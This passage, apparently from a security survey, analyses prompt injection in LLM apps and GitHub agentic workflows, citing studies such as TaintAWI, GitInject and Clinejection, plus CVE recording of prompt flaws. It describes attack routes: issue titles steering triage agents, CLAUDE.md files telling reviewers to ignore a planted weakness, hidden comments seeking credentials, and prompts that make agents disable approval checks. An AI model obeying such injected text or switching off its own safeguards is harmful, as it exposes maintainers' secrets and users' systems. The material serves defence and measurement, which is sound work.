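The format check is an allowlist, and `customer.id` comes from the customer's login rather than the model. A malicious review can now at most make the bot show the customer the wrong order from their own account. The original check for `SELECT` did not limit the damage this way, because a `SELECT` query can read any table the program can.

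This design doesn't suit Vanna because its users want to ask questions its developers haven't foreseen. The database can still limit such a program if the program connects through an account that can read only what the user is allowed to see.

Where a program has to run generated code, a sandbox is the most practical fix, but it has to isolate the code properly. PandasAI used a custom sandbox written in Python, and Liu, Deng and colleagues escaped it using the language's built-in features. AutoGPT's containers were stronger, although earlier researchers had escaped them by overwriting a configuration file. Even an attacker confined to a container can steal any API key stored there. All 16 apps on which Liu, Deng and colleagues ran code also allowed that code to contact outside servers, which is how an attacker would take lasting control.

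The two protected apps in that study ran the generated code in the visitor's browser. This protects the server completely from that code, but the browser version of Python loads slowly and supports fewer libraries. Running the code in the browser also doesn't protect the visitor from instructions hidden in someone else's data.

### Why rewording the prompt is not a fix

A developer could instead tell the model never to write dangerous code, but the program should enforce that limit. If the model writes dangerous code even once, the program will still run it.

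Many attacks don't have to overcome such instructions. Liu, Deng and colleagues ran code on 16 apps. Seven of these attacks required no special technique, seven required wording designed to get round the model's instructions or safety training, and two required a sandbox escape. Exploiting 14 of the 34 vulnerabilities that AgentFuzz found also required such wording, and simple, well-known techniques were enough. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian cite similar results for database chatbots, where attackers got round prompts that prohibited deleting or changing data.

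Prompt wording has some effect on whether attacks succeed. Liu, Deng and colleagues found that long, detailed templates sometimes stopped an attack by accident, apparently because they drew the model's attention away from the attacker's text. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian found large differences among seven models in their own test application. A better prompt or model can make attacks fail more often, but neither limits the damage when an attack succeeds, and an operator may switch models at any time.

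### Automatic repair

Ma and colleagues also tested whether coding agents could repair these flaws. In the first version of the study, they built working copies of 101 vulnerable programs and gave them to five agents. Each agent was tested with GPT-4o and with GPT-5.2-Codex, a 2025 model. Two of the agents handled only Python, so they received 71 of the programs. Five researchers judged the patches by hand, because a patch can block the known attack and still leave the flaw in place.

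The ten combinations succeeded in 264 of 890 attempts, or 30 percent. The best combination, the agent OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, repaired 54 of the 101. The revised version of the study gives an average success rate of 25.8 percent.

Ma and colleagues compare OpenHands's 53 percent repair rate with its 72 percent on what they call traditional vulnerabilities. The 72 percent comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of ordinary software issues, so it doesn't show that flaws involving models are harder to repair than other security flaws. A more useful comparison is within their own data, where OpenHands repaired 8 of the 28 prompt injection flaws (29 percent) and 46 of the other 73 flaws (63 percent).

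Most patches that failed review either left the program open to attack or broke something users needed. To fix an SQL flaw in LlamaIndex, CVE-2024-12909, an agent wrapped the model's query in a function that marks text as SQL. This looked like a standard database repair, but the database still ran whatever the model had written. An agent's patch for Vanna blocked the attack, but it allowed so few Python operations that Vanna's normal charts stopped working too.

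## Issue and pull-request text in coding workflows

Software projects also run models on their own repositories, where the untrusted text comes from bug reports and proposed code changes. On most public GitHub projects, anyone with an account can open an issue (a public report or request). Many projects now have a model read each new issue to label it, answer it or look for duplicates. An automated job whose model can act, for example by editing files or running commands, is called an agentic workflow.

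### How an issue gets into a prompt

GitHub Actions runs a project's automated jobs. A maintainer writes a workflow file that names an event, such as a new issue, and lists steps. When the event happens, GitHub starts a temporary machine, called a runner, to carry out the steps. A step can run a shell command or call an action, which is a published, reusable component. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish an action that starts their coding agent on the runner. The runner may also hold an access token for the repository, cloud credentials and keys for publishing packages (Microsoft, 2026).

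Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, illustrate the problem with a workflow from openai/codex, the public repository of OpenAI's coding agent. It labels new issues. This version is simplified further:

```yaml
on:
  issues: {types: [opened]}
jobs:
  get-labels:
    outputs:
      labels: ${{ steps.codex.outputs.final-message }}     # 3
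    steps:
      - id: codex
        uses: openai/codex-action@v1
        with:
          allow-users: "*"                                 # 1
          prompt: |                                        # 2
            Pick suitable labels for the issue below.
            Title: ${{ github.event.issue.title }}
            Text: ${{ github.event.issue.body }}
            Answer with a JSON list called "labels".
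  apply-labels:
    needs: get-labels
    steps:
      - env:
          NUMBER: ${{ github.event.issue.number }}
          LABELS: ${{ needs.get-labels.outputs.labels }}
        run: |                                             # 4
          for label in $(echo "$LABELS" | jq -r '.labels[]'); do
            gh issue edit "$NUMBER" --add-label "$label"
          done
```

1. The asterisk lets any GitHub user start the agent by opening an issue.
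2. GitHub replaces each expression in double braces with its value before the agent starts. The agent therefore receives a single prompt that mixes the maintainers' instructions with a stranger's title and text.
3. The workflow passes the agent's final message to a second job.
4. A script in the second job reads the labels from that message and adds them to the issue.

By the authority test, the prompt has a construction flaw, because it presents a stranger's words as part of the maintainers' request.

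This workflow contains both patterns that Wang and colleagues define. In the prompt-to-agent pattern, untrusted text reaches the prompt of an agent that has tools, so an attacker may be able to direct those tools. In the prompt-to-script pattern, untrusted text influences a model's answer, which a script then uses.

The script here takes the issue number from GitHub rather than from the agent, so an attacker can only mislabel their own issue. An example workflow that Google published for its Gemini agent checked the labels in the model's answer but let the model choose the issue number too, so text in one issue could change the labels on another. Google has since fixed it.

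GitHub's template for summarizing new issues had a more serious flaw. It pasted the model's summary between quotation marks in a shell command. As in SQL injection, a quotation mark in the summary could make the shell run whatever followed it as a command. In late February 2026, GitHub changed the template to pass the summary in an environment variable, which the shell treats as data. An attacker can still influence the summary but can no longer use it to run commands.

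### TaintAWI's rules

Wang and colleagues first surveyed 1,033 actions, mostly from the "AI-assisted" category of GitHub's marketplace, using a language model to read each one's settings and documentation. They found that 453 let a workflow's author supply a prompt, 371 pass on the model's output, and only 21 can restrict who triggers them.

The last figure understates how common protection is in practice. The 1,033 actions include 301 that do not use a language model, and the 21 include Anthropic's claude-code-action, by far the most popular, which appears in 5,212 of the collected workflows.

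They then built TaintAWI, a static analyzer that applies five rules to a workflow file:

1. Text that an outsider can write is tainted. This includes issues, pull requests, comments, branch names and commit messages.
2. Taint follows the text through variables, files and the outputs of steps and jobs.
3. If tainted text reaches the prompt of an agent with tools, the workflow has a prompt-to-agent path.
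4. If tainted text reaches any model's prompt, the model's output is tainted too.
5. If tainted output reaches an operation that can change something, such as a command that edits an issue, the workflow has a prompt-to-script path.

TaintAWI then drops any path that an outsider cannot trigger. To identify these paths, it looks for a list of permitted users in the action's settings or a condition in the workflow that limits the job to maintainers. It ignores lists that permit everyone.

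An analyzer should not treat an instruction to ignore injection attempts as a barrier. Wang and colleagues reason that the instruction is part of the same text as the attack, and the same model has to interpret both. A check on the user's permissions runs outside the model, so the text of an issue cannot change its result. In tests by McCauley and colleagues, warnings helped some models, but not consistently.

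### What TaintAWI found in 13,392 workflows

Wang and colleagues ran TaintAWI on 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories. It flagged 519, and they manually confirmed that 496 were exploitable, a precision of 95.6 percent. Of these, 343 were new, and other people had already reported the remaining 153, which were still unfixed.

About 3.7 percent of the workflows had a confirmed flaw, meaning that an outsider's text could reach the agent or the script with no effective safeguard to stop it. This figure doesn't measure how often a particular model would obey that text.

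The flaws break down as follows. A workflow can appear in more than one row of each group:

| | Confirmed flaws | Share of 496 |
|---|---|---|
| **Where the text came from** | | |
| Issue title or body | 429 | 86.5% |
| Pull-request title or body | 50 | 10.1% |
| Comment or review | 24 | 4.8% |
| Branch name or commit data | 18 | 3.6% |
| **Pattern** | | |
| Prompt-to-script | 419 | 84.5% |
| Prompt-to-agent | 103 | 20.8% |
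| Both | 26 | 5.2% |
| **What an attacker could affect** | | |
| Issues, labels and other GitHub data | 391 | 78.8% |
| Shell commands or tools | 307 | 61.9% |
| Files | 81 | 16.3% |
| Network requests | 4 | 0.8% |

The breakdown doesn't separate mild cases from serious ones, so a workflow that lets attackers mislabel their own issue counts the same as one that lets them run commands. Copying also inflates the total, since 93 of the 519 flagged workflows used the old version of GitHub's summary template.

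The rate varies enormously between actions. Dividing the confirmed flaws by the number of workflows that use each action gives:

| Action | Workflows | Confirmed flaws | Rate | Can restrict who starts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude-code-action (Anthropic) | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% | Yes |
| codex-action (OpenAI) | 492 | 14 | 2.8% | Yes |
| claude-code-base-action (Anthropic) | 227 | 20 | 8.8% | No |
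| run-gemini-cli (Google) | 244 | 31 | 12.7% | No |
| ai-inference (GitHub) | 795 | 393 | 49.4% | No |

The two actions with built-in restrictions have the lowest rates. The restrictions probably explain much, but not all, of the difference, because people also use these actions for different jobs. GitHub's ai-inference mainly returns text, so its users often write a script that uses the answer.

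Few maintainers add their own restrictions. TaintAWI found tainted paths in 881 workflows before it checked for restrictions, and an effective restriction blocked the path in 362 of them. The action's own settings provided a restriction in 335 of those 362 workflows, while maintainers had written one into only 56 (29 had both).

The 496 confirmed flaws are a minimum. Wang and colleagues also ran four other scanners and checked 100 alerts from each that TaintAWI had not raised. Of these 400 alerts, 13 were real flaws. If that rate held for all such alerts, TaintAWI would have missed about 190 flaws, or fewer if the scanners flagged the same workflows. The other scanners found at most 78 of the 496 and no prompt-to-script flaws, but none of them followed data through a model's answer.

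Wang and colleagues chose 187 of the new flaws to disclose, all in repositories with at least one star or a successful workflow run. For 102 of these, the repository had no private way to report a vulnerability, so they asked the maintainers to set one up and withheld the details. They formally reported the other 85. They received 26 replies, and maintainers accepted or fixed 24 of the flaws.

### PromptPwnd and Clinejection

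Daelman's *PromptPwnd*, published by Aikido in December 2025, reported that the pattern affected at least five Fortune 500 companies and Google's repository for Gemini CLI, its coding agent. Google's workflow put the issue's title and body into environment variables, which prevents shell injection but not prompt injection. The agent could edit issues, and the runner held a GitHub token and a Gemini key. In a private copy with test credentials, Aikido filed an issue that got the agent to publish the token and key in the issue's text. Google fixed the workflow within four days.

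By default, the Claude and Codex actions run only for people with write access to the repository. A maintainer can remove this limit with one setting, as openai/codex did for its labelling workflow. The Codex action also restricts the agent's privileges on the runner, and Daelman considers it vulnerable only if a maintainer has weakened both safeguards. According to CyberScoop's *More evidence your AI agents can be turned against you*, some of the affected projects let only trusted maintainers carry out major tasks, while in others an outsider could start the job by filing an issue.

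Cline, a coding tool with millions of installations, removed the limit in December 2025. Its workflow ran Claude on every new issue, put the issue's title in the prompt, and let the agent run shell commands. In *Clinejection*, adnanthekhan (2026) tested the workflow in a copy of the repository. In every attempt, a title written to look like an error message got Claude Opus 4.5 to install a package that ran the researcher's code.

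The triage job had a restricted GitHub token and no access to the credentials for publishing Cline. But GitHub lets workflows in a repository share a cache of downloaded files, and Cline's nightly release job loaded its software libraries from that cache. Both jobs stored these libraries under the same name (Willison, 2026). Code running in the triage job could therefore replace them with altered copies, which the release job would later run with access to the publishing credentials. The credentials for nightly releases could also be used to publish the main product.

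The researcher reported this on 1 January 2026, got no answer after several attempts, and published the details on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow that day and replaced its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token (npm is a public registry of JavaScript packages). On 17 February, someone used the still-valid token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program that also installed another program, OpenClaw, on users' computers. Cline withdrew its recommendation of that version about eight hours later.

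Nobody has publicly proved that the attacker obtained the token through an issue. AI Incident Database's *Cline CLI* describes the triage workflow as "reportedly" exploited. The researcher found signs of a tampered cache in failed release jobs from late January and early February but could not establish how the intruder got in, though the triage workflow is the most obvious route.

### GitInject's tests of real agents

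Both cases involved a few agents with generous permissions. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven attacks on workflows for Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cline. The researchers created a temporary repository for each run and executed the real workflow on GitHub, since a simulation can miss details of the runner. AgentDojo, for example, wrongly predicted that 10 of 14 successful attacks would fail. Most workflows were used as the vendors supplied them, but the researchers changed the Gemini workflow's trigger so that the workflow could use its API key on outsiders' pull requests.

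They delivered attacks in two ways. Some were in the text of an issue or pull request. Others were in a configuration file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that the attacker added to the proposed code. Coding agents read these files as standing instructions from the project's owner. The workflow fetches the proposed code before starting the agent, so a stranger's file can instruct the agent that is about to review that stranger's code. The table shows how many attacks worked on each model:

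| Model | In issue or pull-request text | In a configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

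Of the nine models tested, only the oldest OpenAI model, from 2024, and two small Gemini models obeyed instructions in issue or pull-request text. Seven obeyed instructions in a configuration file. Eclipse Theia had the same flaw with prompt templates.

In one attack, a pull request added a security check with a subtle weakness. It also added a CLAUDE.md file with an instruction for the reviewer to leave comparisons like the one in this check to another team. Claude did not mention the weakness in its review, but found it when the file was absent.

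The zeros in the table don't show that a model is safe. Isbarov and colleagues ran each attack five times, and five failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 43 percent. They also used fixed attacks, and a different attack succeeded against Cline's workflow on Claude Opus 4.5. The table also omits an attack that only wastes money, in which a very long pull request made every provider's agent do extra work. Each attack cost the owner up to $1.11 on Claude Opus 4.7.

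The researchers then tried several defenses against the nine attacks that arrive by pull request, and checked whether the agent could still do five ordinary reviews:

| Defense | Attacks that still worked | Reviews completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Don't leave the GitHub token in the downloaded files | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Remove Markdown files, including CLAUDE.md | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
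| All three of the above | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Stop the agent from merging code | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 |

The first defense takes one line in the workflow file and had no downside in these tests, so every project should use it. Restricting runs to trusted authors stopped all nine attacks because they all came from outsiders, but it also denies outside contributors automatic reviews.

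### Hidden text addressed to agents

To learn how often people attempt such attacks, Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text. They looked for HTML comments, which GitHub doesn't display but which an agent usually receives along with everything else. About 4.9 million items contained hidden text after they had filtered out routine markers from bots. Language models narrowed these down, and the researchers discarded text that came from projects' own templates. They then checked the remaining 5,251 by hand and found 2,281 with text meant for an AI agent:

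| Purpose | Items | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | 67% | An agent marks an issue as taken so that others skip it |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | 16% | A team asks its AI reviewer to write in Japanese |
| Defense | 345 | 15% | A project tells contributors' agents not to fill in the human's section |
| Attack | 43 | 2% | An issue tells a labelling agent to send out its credentials |

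Attacks were rare, at about one in 3.3 million items, and defensive text was eight times as common. Most of the defensive text consisted of rules for contributors' agents rather than protection against injection. In the largest part of the data, 56 percent of the defensive text included an instruction for agents to leave part of a pull request to a human, and about 32 percent included a request that they identify themselves. Only 4 percent included a trap, such as a request that any agent add robot emojis to the title. Three projects produced 69 percent of this text.

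The language models labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks. Manual checking showed that only 32 of those were attacks, and that the models had given 11 other attacks a different label. A count that relied on the models alone would have been more than 20 times too high.

Of the 43 attacks, 19 tried to steal credentials, 16 tried to get the agent to do something else for the attacker, and eight tried to falsify the agent's verdict. One account made 11 of the attacks by opening issues in its own repositories and asking agents to star its projects. Of the others, 19 targeted projects of large technology companies, and nine named the agent's actual tools or output fields, which the attacker must have looked up in the workflow file. Two attacks from April 2026 targeted the labelling agent in openai/codex.

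Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 attacks against five current models, using simulated tools. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small, fast model, carried out eight, including both of the openai/codex attacks. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra carried out none, though Opus returned no answer in 22 cases, so the legitimate task failed too. Luna followed four of the eight attempts to falsify a verdict but only four of the 19 attempts to steal credentials. This makes sense, because an agent choosing a label has less reason to be suspicious of text about which label to choose. Each model gave only one response per attack, so the test could miss attacks that need several steps.

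The census covers only hidden text, so its rate is a minimum. It would not count an attack in an issue's visible title, like the one that worked on Cline's workflow. It also counts attempts, whereas TaintAWI counts workflows that an attempt could reach.

Text that coordinates a project's own agents may become a bigger problem. The rate at which it appears in new issues and pull requests grew fivefold between June and September 2026, and anyone who can comment can copy its format. In ten projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 markers that record an approval, readiness to merge or a skipped check. They did not see anyone forge a marker that a project actually uses, and they did not test whether the agents check who wrote a marker.

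### Whether permissions are the real flaw

One could argue that the prompt in the labelling workflow is fine and the permissions are wrong. If only maintainers could start the job, the same prompt would contain only issues that maintainers had opened. No outsider could write any part of it, so it would have no flaw under the authority test.

The evidence supports much of this argument. The two actions that can restrict who starts them have the lowest rates of confirmed flaws, and running the job only for trusted authors stopped every attack in GitInject's defense test. If a maintainer has time for only one change, it should probably be to limit who can start the job.

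But the person who starts a job isn't always the person who wrote the text. A maintainer may ask an agent to look into a stranger's issue, and the stranger's words then enter the prompt with the maintainer's permissions. Similarly, Isbarov and colleagues note that when a workflow waits for a maintainer's approval, refusing prevents the attack, but approving restores the full risk. Because TaintAWI checks whether an outsider can start the agent, it may therefore treat some workflows as protected when they are not. Old attacks also stay available, with 34 of the 43 in the census still online and unaltered in November 2026, some in issues that maintainers had closed.

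Wang and colleagues recommend keeping the issue's text out of the prompt by giving the agent only the issue's number and letting it fetch the text with a restricted command. This is a better way to construct the prompt because the text then arrives as a tool result. But Daelman found that when any user could start Claude's action, a token leak was almost always possible, even if Claude had fetched the text itself.

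Narrow permissions limit the damage, but they are hard to get right. Cline restricted its triage job's token but overlooked the shared cache. Anthropic's action removed credentials from the environment where Claude runs shell commands, but Microsoft discovered that Claude's file-reading tool could still reach them. Anthropic fixed this in May 2026, six days after Microsoft's report. Microsoft recommends that a workflow never combine untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside, because this rule doesn't depend on finding every such gap. Cline's workflow had all three.

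Restricting an agent's permissions also can't protect the decision it is there to make. A review agent with no access to credentials can still approve bad code, and a triage agent can still let through an issue it should have stopped. In GitInject's tests, removing the agent's ability to merge did not make its reviews more accurate. Nakibly and Babo advise projects never to let a model's verdict alone open a security gate.

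## When a prompt flaw is recorded as a vulnerability

Wang, Hou and colleagues confirmed 496 exploitable coding workflows in a single scan. Yet GCVE lists only 29 CVEs under CWE-1427, MITRE's category for prompts that mix outside text with the developer's instructions. The latest is from 11 November 2026. Part of this gap comes from the rules for issuing CVEs, and much of the rest from the labels people choose for their records.

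### What a flaw needs before it gets a number

The CVE Program authorizes software makers, security firms and other organizations to assign CVE numbers. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, tell these assigners when to issue one. In outline, four things must be true:

1. Someone has found the flaw, and it is public or soon will be.
2. The product is, or once was, publicly available.
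3. An attacker can use the flaw to gain access, disrupt the product or break some other security policy.
4. An assigner responsible for the product finds the evidence reasonable.

The third condition excludes many prompt construction flaws. The shoe shop's bot has a flaw because its code copies a display name into the system prompt. But if the bot can only chat with the customer who chose the name, an assigner could reasonably find no security impact. If the bot can also look up orders, the same flaw can expose other people's data.

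The second condition excludes the assistant the shop built for its own staff and every other internal tool that outsiders cannot get.

Under the rules, CVE numbers are also assigned per flaw rather than per installation, so products that share vulnerable code share a number. The eight plugins that accepted forged histories ran on about 7,800 websites but would add only about eight CVEs to the total.

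Two mistakes can also end up in one record, because the assigner should treat them as a single vulnerability if they cause harm only in combination. Vanna.AI, for instance, put a visitor's question in a system message and also ran the code the model returned. A record may list several types of weakness but needs only one, and the person filing it may well list only the code execution.

A product's maker usually gets the first chance to assign a number to a flaw. If the flaw is already public and the maker refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising body has to decide whether it is a vulnerability. An assigner who can't reach a clear decision should issue a number. The rules therefore favor recording doubtful cases, although a researcher may have to publish the flaw and dispute a refusal.

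### Three studies and their search terms

Three studies counted vulnerabilities in LLM software more broadly: *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), *Security in the Wild* (Gomez-Rangel, Lee and Liu, 2025), and *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026).

| Study | Where they looked | How they selected records | Period | Total |
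|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Zhao and colleagues | Seven sources, including huntr, MITRE and GitHub | Names of LLM projects with over 1,000 stars | Late 2022 to early 2025 | 529 |
| Gomez-Rangel and colleagues | Security pages of GitHub projects | Popular apps with topics such as "llm", "chatgpt" and "openai", plus three inference frameworks | Start of each project to June 2025 | 50 |
| Shifat and colleagues | GitHub's advisory database | Words such as "llm", "gpt", "claude", "langchain" and "mcp" in the advisory | January 2025 to January 2026 | 295 |

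In the smallest study, 29 of the 50 advisories concern inference frameworks, which are software for running a model on one's own hardware. Most of these advisories report crashes, memory errors or code execution. The other 21 concern apps, and their most common problem, with six cases, is that an attacker can make the server fetch any address the attacker chooses. CWE-1427 does not appear in the breakdown, though 18 of the 50 advisories had no usable classification.

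Those 21 advisories came from ten of the 89 apps that Gomez-Rangel and colleagues selected. The other 79 may be sound, or nobody may have looked at them closely.

Code injection was the most frequent weakness in the 295 advisories, with 24 cases, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialization with 22 each. Shifat and colleagues found no weakness type specific to LLM systems and conclude that LLM software has inherited familiar ones. The keyword search was fairly coarse, and 35 of the 295 advisories affected packages that have little to do with language models.

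### How one study found 98 LLM-specific flaws and another found none

Wang, Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, classed 98 of their 529 vulnerabilities, or 18.5 percent, as specific to LLMs. The two results are compatible because the studies sorted vulnerabilities by different properties. Shifat and colleagues used the CWE labels, which mostly name the operation that did the damage. Wang, Zhao and colleagues asked whether the flaw involved something particular to LLM systems, such as a model file, a prompt template or generated text.

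A flaw in the library spacy-llm illustrates the difference. The software that filled in its prompt templates could also run code, so a malicious template could take over the machine. Shifat and colleagues count this as ordinary code injection. Wang, Zhao and colleagues found seven flaws of the same kind in other records and counted them all as LLM-specific. Neither label is wrong. (It isn't a prompt construction flaw, because the code runs before the model reads anything.)

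Most of the 98 have nothing to do with prompt injection:

| What went wrong | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Unsafe loading of model files, templates, datasets and similar resources | 54 |
| Unchecked model output | 24 |
| Weak access control or unsafe components in tools for managing models | 16 |
| Insecure communication during distributed training | 4 |

Wang, Zhao and colleagues describe the third group as traditional attacks that matter more in an LLM system, so calling them LLM-specific stretches the term. A narrower definition would lower the count, as it did for Ma and colleagues.

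Prompt injection is involved only in the 24 cases of unchecked output, or 4.5 percent of the total. In all 24, it led to a conventional attack: 11 involved code or commands, five involved databases, four involved files, three involved web pages, and one made the server send a request. An injection that only changed what a chatbot said would not fit any of these groups.

MITRE had created an LLM-specific weakness category, CWE-1427, before the first of the 295 advisories appeared, but it shows up in a count only if the people filing advisories use it. This also weakens the claim that no LLM-specific weakness emerged.

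In one sample, advisories that involved prompt injection seldom carried the label CWE-1427. Shifat and colleagues randomly selected 100 advisories on packages used in LLM systems and classified them by hand, using a list of LLM risks from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. Prompt injection played a part in 18. The paper lists every CWE that accompanied an OWASP risk at least four times. For prompt injection, the list includes command injection (five times) and malicious scripts in web pages (four times), but not CWE-1427. So at most three of the 18 had that label, and a search for it would have missed at least 15.

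Thirteen of the 18 advisories also involved unsafe handling of the model's output or excessive permissions, which helps explain why people filed them under other weaknesses.

### What the CWE-1427 records contain

The category is small but growing quickly. GCVE listed 19 records in it in mid-October 2026, ten more than about a month earlier. VulnCheck, a security firm, assigned four of the six highest-numbered records.

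Trackers disagree on how many vulnerabilities are filed under CWE-1427, which covers improper neutralization of input used in LLM prompts. In November, vuln.today showed only 17. One record, for a Johnson Controls installer, involves no language model. It describes an attacker with high privileges who gets the program to load the wrong file, so the assigner may have meant CWE-427, which covers uncontrolled search paths.

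These five records show how varied the category is. The severity scores are out of 10 and use two versions of the same scale:

| Record | Untrusted text | Where it entered | What it gained | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab, CVE-2024-3303 | Not stated | Not stated | The contents of a private issue | 6.4 |
| Strands Agents Tools, CVE-2026-18733 | A "crafted prompt" | The agent's input, by a route not stated | Shell commands without human approval | 7.5 |
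| MoviePilot, CVE-2026-77931 | Web pages, search results and torrent metadata | Results of the agent's tools | Shell commands through an administrator's session | 8.7 |
| Vikunja, CVE-2026-123498 | Project titles and tasks | A coding agent's instructions | Commands and file changes on a developer's machine | 2.1 |
| nnU-Net, CVE-2026-44246 | Titles and text of new issues | The prompt of a Claude workflow | Comments and labels on the issue | 7.2 |

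GitLab reserved the vulnerability's number in April 2024, before CWE-1427 existed, and published the record in February 2025. The severity fields in GCVE indicate that the attacker needed an account and some action by another user. The technical reports are not public, so an outsider can't tell whether GitLab built the prompt badly or the model followed instructions in text that was correctly placed.

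Strands Agents Tools is Amazon's library of ready-made tools for agents. Its shell tool requires a person's approval before it runs a command, unless a parameter called `non_interactive` is true. The model could set that parameter, so an attacker who steered the model could make it turn off the approval step. Amazon fixed this in version 0.8.0, according to GCVE.

Three weeks later, Amazon published a second record for the same library. An attacker could turn off approval in the Python tool by passing a similar setting through another tool. A third record, in October, covered a tool in which an attacker could disable the masking of passwords and keys. In all three cases, a crafted prompt could switch off a safeguard. This could happen even if the application assembled its prompt correctly, so the mistake is better described as giving the model's output too much authority.

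MoviePilot had the same problem. Its agent could confirm a dangerous command on the administrator's behalf, bypassing a list of banned commands. The attacker's text arrived through tools that read web pages and torrent metadata, so the record doesn't show that it entered the prompt under the wrong role.

Vikunja, a task manager, has the clearest prompt construction flaw of the five. Its companion tool for coding agents copied project titles and tasks word for word into what is described in the record as the agent's "authoritative instruction block", so any project member with write access could give instructions to a colleague's agent. The flaw is the same as the display-name one, but the assistant is more powerful. It has the lowest severity score in the table because severity depends on how hard the attack is and how much harm it does, not on how badly the developer built the prompt.

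The nnU-Net workflow had a setting that exempted chosen users from the permission check, and it was set to the login of whoever had opened the issue. Anyone who opened an issue was therefore exempt, and their text went directly into the agent's prompt.

Another recorded vulnerability involves tool descriptions. OpenHuman, a desktop assistant, passed the names and descriptions of tools from outside servers to its model unchanged. According to vuln.today, the assistant's prompt-injection detector screened only user messages.

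### Whose fault an injection is

Makers who file these records usually treat injection as a bug in their application. In October 2026 GitLab disclosed another flaw, CVE-2026-96893, that could make commands run under other users' names. The cause listed in the record is improper handling of special elements in "AI conversation context construction". GitLab, Amazon, Vikunja, nnU-Net and OpenHuman fixed their flaws by releasing new versions of their own software, without waiting for a better model.

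MITRE's entry for CWE-1427 attributes the weakness partly to the model itself. It describes LLMs as "designed to treat all instructions as legitimate" and lists training among the stages at which the weakness can arise. David C similarly argues that models have no security boundary between instructions and data.

Under the CVE rules, this disagreement affects how many CVEs are assigned. When a product is vulnerable because it uses another product's functionality, the assigner must determine whether there is a secure way to use that functionality. If there is, each vulnerable product gets its own CVE; otherwise, a single CVE covers them all. If the view that nobody can use a model securely is taken literally, every application's prompt injection flaw would fall under the same CVE.

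Assigners have instead given applications separate CVE numbers. This is right because an application that skips an available precaution has a flaw of its own. The shop, for example, can't stop its model from following instructions in a review, but it can have the model supply an order number instead of a database query. The CVE program's AI working group took a similar view, according to the minutes of a CVE Board meeting. It stressed that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models, and it had drafted guidance on when flaws in AI systems should receive CVE numbers.

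The hardest cases are those where a vendor accepts the risk. In a 2024 version of its bug bounty rules, Microsoft lists prompt injections that "only affect the attacker" among the submissions that typically earn no reward. The engineer John Russell later reported four problems in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, including a leaked system prompt and commands run inside its sandbox. HackingPassion reports that Microsoft closed the cases because they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities". According to TecnetOne, people then argued over whether these were real threats or known limitations of language models.

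Microsoft does act on some injections. HackingPassion also describes a Copilot attack in which one click on a link let an attacker keep extracting data from the victim's session, and Microsoft patched the flaw. In August 2026, Microsoft also filed its own CWE-1427 record for a spoofing flaw in Edge on iOS. Its bounty rule sensibly distinguishes attacks that harm someone else from attacks that affect only the person making them.

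Other assigners use different criteria. VulnCheck assigned a CVE number to OpsTree REMS, a monitoring product, because a logged-in user could get its chat assistant to reveal the system prompt. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, assigned one to the Millie chatbot because users could get it to answer forbidden questions and do unrelated work at the company's expense. The Millie record has a severity of 8.7, compared with 2.1 for Vikunja. Neither case is a prompt construction flaw by the authority test, since nothing in the records suggests that the user's words reached the model as anything other than user text.

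The CVE rules give vendors a good argument against such records. Under those rules, bypassing an "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation technique should not normally count as a vulnerability, and a model's training to stay on topic looks like such a technique. The argument does not apply to MoviePilot. Its list of banned commands was also imperfect, but the vulnerability was that a stranger's text could run commands as an administrator. The rules also bar assigners from refusing a CVE number solely because the product uses AI.

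### Which questions CVE totals can answer

A CVE record is most useful to someone who runs the product, because it identifies the affected versions and often the one that fixes the flaw. Researchers can also combine these records with internet scans. Wang, Zhao and colleagues found 63,243 live LLM services and estimated that 45.6 percent had at least one known vulnerability that an attacker could exploit remotely. This rate covers only self-hosted services that are reachable from the internet. It also includes every kind of vulnerability, so it can't be used to estimate how common prompt flaws are.

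Vulnerability totals can also show which harms people report after an injection, and the 24 cases of unchecked output are useful evidence of that. The totals are poor evidence of whether software is getting worse, because they rise when more people search for vulnerabilities. Of the 529 vulnerabilities, 348 came from huntr, which pays for reports.

The effort put into finding vulnerabilities is changing fast. Participants at a July 2026 conference reported sharply higher workloads from vulnerabilities, according to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026). The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would create a special role for AI companies, which may find flaws faster than the existing process can handle them. If the number of CWE-1427 records doubles next year, better searching alone could explain the increase.

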